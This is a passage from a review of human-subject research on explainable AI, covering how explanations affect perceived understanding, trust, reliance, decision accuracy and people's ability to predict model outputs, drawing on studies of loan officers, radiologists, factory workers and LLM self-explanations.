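In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short videos of a lecturer delivering the same script. In one she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly, while in the other she hunched over her notes and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount on the test.

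Fluency can raise people's judgments of their learning without changing how much they learn. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues found that the two can even move in opposite directions. They randomly assigned students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked on the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The groups later switched formats for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt they had learned less.

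A plausible reason is that students who try a problem before seeing the solution get stuck and notice that they are stuck. A good lecturer makes each step look obvious, and a student who follows every step has no chance to find out whether she could have taken it herself. In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, Osano (2026) draws on research into "desirable difficulties" to similarly argue that conditions in which learning feels easiest often build the least durable skills.

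For anyone who selects explanations by rating, the physics result is more worrying than the lecture videos. Selecting for ratings wastes effort on polish if polish raises ratings and does nothing else, but it can remove the effort that helps people learn if that effort also lowers their ratings. This is the negative correlation between understanding and persuasiveness that can make the top-rated explanation worse than a random pick.

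### Explanations with nothing in them

A stricter test of self-report is to ask people to rate a *placebo explanation*, which contains no useful information. The idea goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience was small.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave placebo explanations to people learning when Americans should claim Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later means larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long a person lives and, for couples, on both spouses' benefits. The researchers took the correct answers from an online calculator and divided 189 people into three equal groups.

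Everyone practiced on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. The first group got nothing else. The second group also got a placebo explanation from an "AI agent" that only restated the answer, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got a real reason, for example that this person will live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without explanations.

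On the new cases, people who had received real explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The difference between real and placebo explanations was statistically clear. The evidence that real explanations were better than none was weaker, because the difference was significant for the bonuses people earned for accuracy but not for the errors themselves.

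After the test, participants rated their experience on seven-point scales.

| What people rated | Real compared with placebo explanations | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | Equivalent to within half a point | −0.07 |
| How much the explanations helped | No clear difference, and no clear equivalence | −0.32 |
| How well practice prepared them | No clear difference, and no clear equivalence | −0.39 |

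Satisfaction with the agent did not distinguish the two kinds of explanation and was almost unrelated to how well people did. But two of its three items measured enjoyment of the agent or the collaboration rather than understanding. The rating of how much the explanations helped is closer to a measure of perceived understanding. It was somewhat higher for the real explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 63 people per group, the study is too small to settle whether that rating would separate real explanations from empty ones.

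People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.39. These results look more encouraging, but participants saw their error and bonus after every test case and rated their experience only at the end. Those who had earned good bonuses had reason to think the practice had prepared them well, whether or not they could have judged this beforehand. Bank officers asked to rate an explanation right after reading it wouldn't have this feedback.

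Shymanski and colleagues predicted that people who got placebo explanations would be more satisfied with the practice section than people who got no explanation, but they found no significant difference. The other placebo studies they review had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebo explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did, whereas Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps of an image classifier's reasoning led to different levels of confidence. People can sometimes tell that an explanation is empty, perhaps more easily when they can check it against a picture.

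### Perceived understanding of AI systems

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI. They gave people *local* explanations, each covering a single decision, and asked them to rate their understanding of the system. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, people overrated their understanding, especially if they were not experts in the subject, and lowered their ratings after a test on how the system behaves.

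Local explanations seem likely to produce this illusion. An officer who reads that one application failed because of debt and another because of a short job history has learned something true about each decision. But she still doesn't know how the system weighs debt against job history, or what it does when an applicant has little of either. Each explanation is complete for the decision it covers, so nothing in it shows her what is missing.

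In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The study measured confidence in the AI rather than understanding, since someone can be sure that an answer is right without following the explanation. But it shows how a developer could raise people's confidence just by having the model write more.

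*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on perceived understanding. The study used seven charts of the kind XAI methods produce, such as a heatmap over a circuit board and a plot of the factors behind a patient's mortality risk. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote an explanation of each chart. The 128 participants saw all seven charts both with and without the explanations, in either order. For each chart, they rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted its prediction.

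The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in perceived understanding is equivalent to about one rating in three going up by a point and the rest staying the same. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and rose more among people who seldom used XAI tools. An earlier run with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains.

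Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could demonstrate understanding. No one had to predict an output, spot an error or answer a question about a chart, and the researchers leave such tests to future work. They acknowledge that their results are consistent with the text helping people understand the charts and also with it giving them an illusion of understanding.

People rated a chart with text against a chart without text. There was no placebo text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having any fluent text on the page. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the explanation, a difference that could be chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have skimmed it.

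The researchers also prompted the model to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include any accuracy improvements from the original study. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap therefore ended with the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This is useful to know, but it is an argument for trusting the system, not an explanation of how it works. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, though its initial rating was among the lowest and so had plenty of room to rise.

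Truss and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood more. For each additional point that a participant's understanding rating rose, their trust rating tended to rise by an additional 0.68. Multiplying this by the 0.35 gain in perceived understanding gives 0.24, nearly the whole gain in trust. But the same people gave both ratings for the same chart, using one item each, so a general good impression of the page would have raised both. The researchers caution that the analysis doesn't establish a cause.

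### The case for asking anyway

Researchers keep using self-reports partly because they are easy to collect. A single item takes a few seconds to answer and works for any system, whereas a quiz requires someone to write questions and know the answers. For a complex AI system, those answers may be hard to find.

Self-reports also capture things that a quiz misses. An officer who finds an explanation confusing may stop reading explanations, however much she would have learned from them. She is also in a good position to say whether an explanation is useful for her own goals. A low rating is probably more informative than a high one, because people have fewer reasons to feel confused by something they understood than to feel comfortable with something they didn't. But the physics students are a reason not to rely on this too heavily.

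Asking people to explain first can make self-reports more accurate. The bank could take the explanation away and have the officer write down why the system rejected the applicant and what would have changed its decision. If she can't, she finds out before she rates her understanding. Training may also help. Wilson cites a 2019 experiment in which people who got feedback on how well their confidence matched their performance became better at judging their own performance, even on new kinds of task.

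Having officers write an explanation before they rate their understanding mostly addresses overconfidence, but the bank may need to rank the explanations it gives them. If one explanation's rating drops from 6 to 5 and another's from 5 to 4, the first still ranks higher. Explaining first changes the bank's choice only if ratings fall further for explanations that merely read well. To check this, the bank would have to compare the new ratings with a test of what officers learned, and it could grade what they wrote as that test.

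## Trials of explainable AI: trust, reliance and decision accuracy

A bank explains an AI system's verdicts to its loan officers mainly to help them make better decisions. An officer who understands why the system rejected an applicant should be more likely to notice when the rejection is a mistake. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by looking at what people decide, without asking them what they understood.

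### Isolating the explanation

The standard trial has three groups, or arms. Suppose the bank randomly assigns its officers to these arms and has them all judge old applications whose outcomes it knows. The first group decides alone, the second sees the AI's verdict, and the third sees the verdict with an explanation.

Suppose officers working alone get 65% of the applications right, those who see only the AI's verdict get 78%, and those who also see an explanation get 79%. Comparing the last group with the officers working alone gives a gain of 14 points, but 13 of those points come with the verdict alone. Comparing the two groups with AI advice isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs between them. The group working alone shows whether the advice helps at all.

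In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran a trial of this kind with 300 people. Half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether a person had a high income. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction.

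On the income task, people with explanations did clearly better than people working alone. But people who saw only the AI's prediction also did better, and the difference between the two AI groups could easily have been due to chance. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right only about 69% of the time, all three groups did about equally well. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that explanations improve decisions.

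Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The explanations didn't measurably improve that ability. Of the 200 people who got advice, 14 were more accurate than the AI had been on their cases, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

### More accurate without being more discerning

Even when people with explanations do better than people with advice alone, they may not have understood anything more. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and an officer accepts a share *p* of its right verdicts and a share *q* of its wrong ones. With only two possible verdicts, she gives the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one, so her accuracy is

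*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

If an explanation makes her more willing to accept any verdict, raising *p* and *q* by the same amount *d*, her accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and she accepts 5 percentage points more of its verdicts, her accuracy rises by 4 points. It rises because she agrees more often with a system that is usually right, even though she is no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would not change her accuracy.

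Decision accuracy is therefore also a proxy that a developer can game by making explanations more persuasive. To catch this, researchers have to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice separately. An explanation that helps people judge the advice should raise the rate at which they follow right advice (*p*) without raising the rate at which they follow wrong advice (*q*), or lower *q* without lowering *p*.

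Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier trials had mostly used AI systems much more accurate than the people they advised. In one trial, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that provided explanations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

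Bansal and colleagues instead picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone who got advice, including the group without explanations, also saw how confident the AI was. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, or a passage one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments for the AI's answer, and the researchers wrote equally confident arguments for its wrong answers.

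On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence did better than both, at 89%. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had chosen what to highlight.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects don't show in the averages. The AI was right on about 84% of the beer reviews, so the drop in accuracy when it was wrong would have to be about five times as large as the gain when it was right for the two to cancel out.

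When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of its mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot, and participants learned the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed these mistakes and came to rely on the AI less.

Another version of the explanation highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. To do better, people who doubted the AI's answer had to find the right one themselves.

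### Doctors reading X-rays

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training, so their results might not carry over to professionals. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

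Each participant read 20 X-rays with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap showing which areas had influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Because participants always had the AI's advice, the trial can isolate the effect of the explanations but can't show whether the advice itself helped.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were 6.2% less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3% less accurate than people with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written explanation, and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions.

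Three experienced radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. Whether more correct explanations were safer depended on the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong but its written explanation was comparatively correct, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the advice than when they had no explanation. An explanation can accurately describe real features of an X-ray while supporting the wrong diagnosis, so a doctor who checks the description will find nothing wrong with it.

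Explanations were most useful when right suggestions came with sound explanations and wrong ones came with visibly poor explanations. In those cases, people who had both a heatmap and text were 6.3% more accurate than people with no explanation. This pairing is hard to arrange deliberately, because a developer who knew which suggestions were wrong could correct them. The finding also means that making an AI's writing more polished and medically plausible could remove the clues doctors use to notice errors.

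### What people prefer

On average, the doctors and students in Kayser and colleagues' trial ranked the AI that wrote explanations as their favorite, closely followed by the one that gave both written explanations and heatmaps. They ranked the heatmap-only AI last, slightly below the one that gave no explanation. They also thought the heatmap-only AI was on average 17% less accurate than the one that only wrote explanations, although all four were equally accurate.

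Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made the AI seem more useful without measurably improving people's decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the human-picked highlights, with both sides shown when the AI was unsure, said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its advice and confidence. The corresponding figures for the LSAT were 63% and 45%.

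*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's preferences and their performance on an easier task would predict which explanation works better in practice. The study used photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either a list of the main ingredients it had recognized or four photos of meals it had classed as similar.

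In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a form of forward simulation. They got 64% right with either of the two kinds of explanation. Most (62%) said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed photos, and they trusted it slightly more.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and some saw its answer with an explanation, which changed from one kind to the other halfway through the session. This time, most people (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients. They trusted it more and found it more helpful. A developer who had relied on preferences from the prediction task would have misjudged what people wanted when they made real decisions.

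The developer would also have gone wrong by choosing the explanations people preferred, which were the ingredient lists. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were right 48% of the time with lists and 63% with photos. When the AI was right, the scores were close, at 81% with lists and 78% with photos. Overall accuracy, weighted by how often the AI was right, comes to about 73% with lists and 74% with photos, so it would not have shown the gap that appeared when the AI was wrong. Ratings of how well people understood the AI's recommendations didn't show it either.

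Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort when they can. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can glance at it and accept the advice, especially if checking a list of ingredients seems to take effort. The researchers found some support for this when they had eleven people think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the photos, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking through each decision made them pay more attention to the explanations.

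This trial also gives some evidence in favor of explanations. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The size of the gain is uncertain because the answer-only group had just 19 people, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Saying you trust it and following its advice

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reported trust in an AI with their reliance on it. The researchers asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI also gave a prediction for each student, and it was wrong about four of them. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

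Trust, as reported on a questionnaire, had a correlation of 0.25 with how often participants agreed with the AI, so it accounted for only about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in agreement. About half of the participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Among them, reported trust had the same correlation with how often they switched to the AI's answer when the two differed.

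A person can agree with an AI without trusting it, since she may have reached the same answer on her own. Spillner and colleagues therefore also counted how often people switched answers.

The true relationship could be stronger than 0.25, because 15 cases give only a rough measure of how much someone relies on the AI. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, luck alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 12.5 observed. Luck would account for less than this if participants agreed with the AI much more often about some students than others, but it probably explains a good part of the differences between participants, and no questionnaire could have predicted that part. Even so, at least in short experiments, a trust score is a poor substitute for counting how often people agree with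 the AI.

Explanations had no significant overall effect on reported trust or on overreliance. Among people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's answer, reported trust was somewhat higher with explanations than without (3.34 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw the AI's answer from the start, it was somewhat lower with explanations (3.09 versus 3.25). Researchers who used only one of these procedures could have concluded that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which procedure they chose.

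Spillner and colleagues also found that predicting first made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but their participants did an imagined job where mistakes had no consequences. Researchers have recommended predicting first to make people think for themselves, and an earlier study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that it reduced overreliance.

### The average effect on accuracy

Most single trials are too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis has a better chance because it pools the results of many trials. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. It expressed each result as a standardized difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy within the groups.

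People who got AI advice with explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who got AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Alufaisan and colleagues' trial, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so gains of these sizes would be about 6 points and 1 point.

The true gain over advice alone may be smaller than that. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The average gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not significantly different from zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall estimate to 0.07, which is no longer significant.

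A single trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 in each group for each task, so they could have found no clear benefit even if there was a small one. Their result is still evidence against the large benefits that people often hope explanations will bring.

Haag found no significant differences between kinds of explanation, such as those that list important features, show similar examples or describe what would change the output. About half of the variation between results went beyond chance, but that share fell to 15% when he removed five of the 68 estimates. Most of the trials are consistent with a similar, small benefit, while explanations in a few settings did much more good or harm.

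Haag's figures cover accuracy while the explanation was on the screen. He excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after a task and then used what they had learned on the next one. If an explanation didn't help an officer with today's applications but taught her something about the system that helped her next month, his analysis would not count that later benefit.

### Do explanations raise trust?

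In the survey mentioned earlier, Rong and colleagues found that only about half of the user studies reported that explanations increased trust in a system, although developers often assume that explanations have at least this effect. This count can't show how often explanations fail to increase trust, because a study can miss a real effect. If explanations always raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and every study compared two groups of 50 people, only about half of the studies would find a significant increase.

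Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The formula 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) converts a correlation *r* to a standardized difference, which here is about 0.40. Haag's figure for accuracy is 0.09, so explanations appear to raise trust more than four times as much as they raise accuracy.

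That comparison is rough because the formula treats the correlation as if it came from two equal groups, one with explanations and one without. A correlation can also arise in a survey where people who like a system rate it highly on both measures, and then 0.40 is not the effect of giving anyone an explanation.

The two meta-analyses also cover different studies, with different AI systems and tasks. In Atf and Lewis's collection, 60 studies measured trust with various questionnaires or surveys, and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. About 78% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce, so the link between explainability and trust probably differs between settings.

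Trials that measure both trust and accuracy allow a fairer comparison, but their results are inconsistent. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, and accuracy also rose. In Alufaisan and colleagues' trial, explanations changed neither people's accuracy nor their confidence in their decisions. An increase in trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people decide, especially since placebo explanations sometimes raise trust too.

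### When explanations help

Some of the best results for explanations come from people doing tasks like those in their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory looked for defects in images of circuit boards. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. In both, one group saw a score from the AI, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap of the areas the AI flagged as suspicious. Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI.

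The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a person's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images without one. Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, so under plain accuracy people could have scored well by calling every image normal.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
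| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

These gains are large, with standardized differences of about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. The factory workers also found more of the defects with heatmaps (93% compared with 82%). This detection result is the one quoted in the language model's output in Truss and colleagues' study.

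The factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than those without, and took no longer over each image. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists also became more accurate, but they followed more of the AI's predictions whether these were right or wrong. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern on the beer reviews, but here the radiologists gained more from following right advice than they lost from following wrong advice. A hospital might be happy with that result, but it isn't good evidence that the heatmaps helped radiologists recognize the AI's mistakes.

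The difference is likely because the factory workers could check the AI's predictions more easily. They had a picture of a faultless board to compare with, and the heatmap showed them where to look. If it marked a spot where nothing was missing or out of place, they could see that the AI was wrong. People without experience of the job also gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps when the researchers repeated the task online. A radiologist, by contrast, may look at the marked area of a lung, find a faint shadow and still not know whether it is a lesion.

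*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is about explanations that make an AI's answers easier to check. People have a reason to check when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, and each mistake an officer misses creates ten minutes of extra work for her. Checking saves her an average of one minute of extra work per case, so it's worth doing only if it takes less than a minute. If an explanation reduces the checking time from five minutes to thirty seconds, she has a reason to start checking. If she would need four minutes to work through the explanation, she still has no reason to check, and may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable.

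People can read an explanation without checking whether the AI's answer is right. A highlighted sentence in a beer review is quick to read, but it shows only the evidence for the AI's answer, so the reader has to search the rest of the review for what was left out. Similarly, a doctor could confirm everything the written X-ray explanations described and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

Loan decisions are harder to check than circuit boards. If the explanation for a rejection is the applicant's debts, the loan officer can look them up and may catch an error, such as a debt he has already paid off. But if the figures are correct, the explanation does little to help her judge whether he would have repaid the loan, and she can't learn that from his file either.

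## Tests in which people predict what an AI system will do

If the bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether he would have repaid the loan, so it often can't tell whether an officer was right to accept the AI's verdict. But it can always run the AI on an application to see the verdict. A test that asks officers to predict the verdict therefore has a known answer even when nobody knows the right decision.

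In forward simulation, an officer predicts the system's verdict on a new application. In *counterfactual simulation*, she sees an application, the verdict and perhaps an explanation, and predicts what the system would do if some detail were different. For example, she might predict whether it would still reject the applicant if he paid off his car loan.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) give the example of a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are right. When they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, what people inferred from an explanation matched the model's answer only about 80% of the time. Explanations that people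 found more plausible did not lead to more accurate inferences.

### Measuring the gain

Because an officer can predict many verdicts from what she knows about lending, researchers measure the explanations' simulatability as a gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

Suppose officers predict 12 of 20 verdicts correctly without explanations and 15 of 20 with them. The gain is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

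When people already predict well, there is little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. Here that gives 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, so the explanations eliminated 37.5% of the errors. (They used other AI models as the predictors, and found that language models' explanations of their own answers eliminated 11% to 37% of errors.)

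This choice can change which explanation looks better. Suppose a second kind of explanation, tested on easier applications, raises the score from 18 to 19 out of 20. That is a gain of only 5 percentage points, but it halves the number of errors.

People can learn a lot about a system from examples of its outputs alone, so for a fair comparison, the baseline group should see the same examples without the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, add two safeguards. They use equal numbers of cases where the system is right and where it is wrong, so that someone who ignores the system and always gives the true answer scores only 50%. In forward simulation, they also explain different cases from the ones they test, because many explanations reveal the output of the case they explain.

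### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of one system that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and another that classified people as having high or low incomes. They made predictions before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation.

Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME, a method that lists a few features and how much each one counted, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, from about 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of almost 9 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 estimates by grouping the same predictions in two ways, and chance alone would make about one of them significant. Their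 study is therefore weak evidence for any particular method, but it is too small to rule out modest benefits from the others.

One of their examples shows that an accurate explanation may not help people predict what a system will do. The system classified a review as positive, and the explanation was a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this result. The students then had to predict how the system would classify the review when "bittersweet" became "teary" and some other words changed too. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with this prediction.

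The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would answer correctly. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, with 1,150 people and six kinds of heatmap. Participants studied five images with the system's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps, and then repeated this twice. Some participants never saw heatmaps, and others saw a placebo heatmap that the researchers made without using the system.

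In one task, the system was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM, the most helpful kind of heatmap, predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. In a task with leaves from two plant families, three kinds of heatmap helped, though less, including two that had not clearly helped with the huskies. In a third task, with two species of fox that the system often confused, no heatmap helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the system but not what about those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape leads the system to choose which fox.

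People predicted slightly worse with the placebo heatmap than with no heatmap on two of the tasks, and slightly better on the third. The benefits of the real heatmaps therefore probably didn't come from people paying more attention when they had something extra to look at.

Colin and colleagues also measured each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels that its heatmaps marked as important. These scores were poor predictors of which heatmaps helped people, and some of the methods that scored as most faithful were among the least useful. But the six methods' heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

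### Varying only the correctness

To isolate the effect of correctness, Baer and colleagues made their own explanations and controlled how correct they were. Their 200 participants looked at wiggly curves and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to Class A or Class B. The researchers drew each curve at random, then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) somewhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily see which one determined the class. The supposed AI was a rule that always gave the class the researchers had built in.

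A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. For the first group, this was the part with the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part. The heatmap highlighted peaks and valleys the same way, so people had to look at the curve itself to predict the class. They practiced on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout.

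| Correctness of explanation | People | Mean accuracy (guessing gives .50) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People were clearly less accurate with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the less correct explanations could have changed accuracy by anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 2. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people at 70% were already close to guessing.

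The average of .690 combines the scores of people who worked out how to predict the AI and people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, which a guesser has a 0.6% chance of doing. Many of the others scored near 50%. In the groups whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Making the explanations less correct therefore mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well.

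Every group had a heatmap, so the study can't measure how much the heatmaps helped compared with no explanation. It also can't show whether the worst heatmaps failed to help or distracted people from a pattern they would otherwise have noticed.

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked people what pattern the AI used, and only 37 of the 200 named the right one. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 named none. Some of those 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since a rule about an abstract curve is harder to describe than one about a loan. Others may have learned to match shapes to classes without knowing what distinguished the classes.

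People's ratings of the explanations tracked how accurately they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. In that group, the correlations between accuracy and five ratings, including one of how well people understood the AI, ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups they were mostly near zero. With about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of almost .3, so this difference between groups needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a bank couldn't rely on ratings to find out whether its explanations are good, because the ratings would be informative only if the explanations were already correct. Even in the 55% group, where people predicted little better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works.

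### When language models explain themselves

People have to infer a model's rule from a heatmap, but a language model can state its reasons in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these reasons help people predict the model's answers. They asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They showed 28 people a question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one that GPT-4 had written.

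With explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain so small that it could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than the change in accuracy would justify. Some of that rise may have come from people having already thought about the questions, since the round with explanations always came second.

In a study of 200 people using a system that classified the sentiment of texts, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026, *Perceived System Predictability*) similarly found that explanations changed how predictable people felt the system was, but not how well they predicted it. Making the system behave more randomly lowered people's accuracy without making the system feel less predictable.

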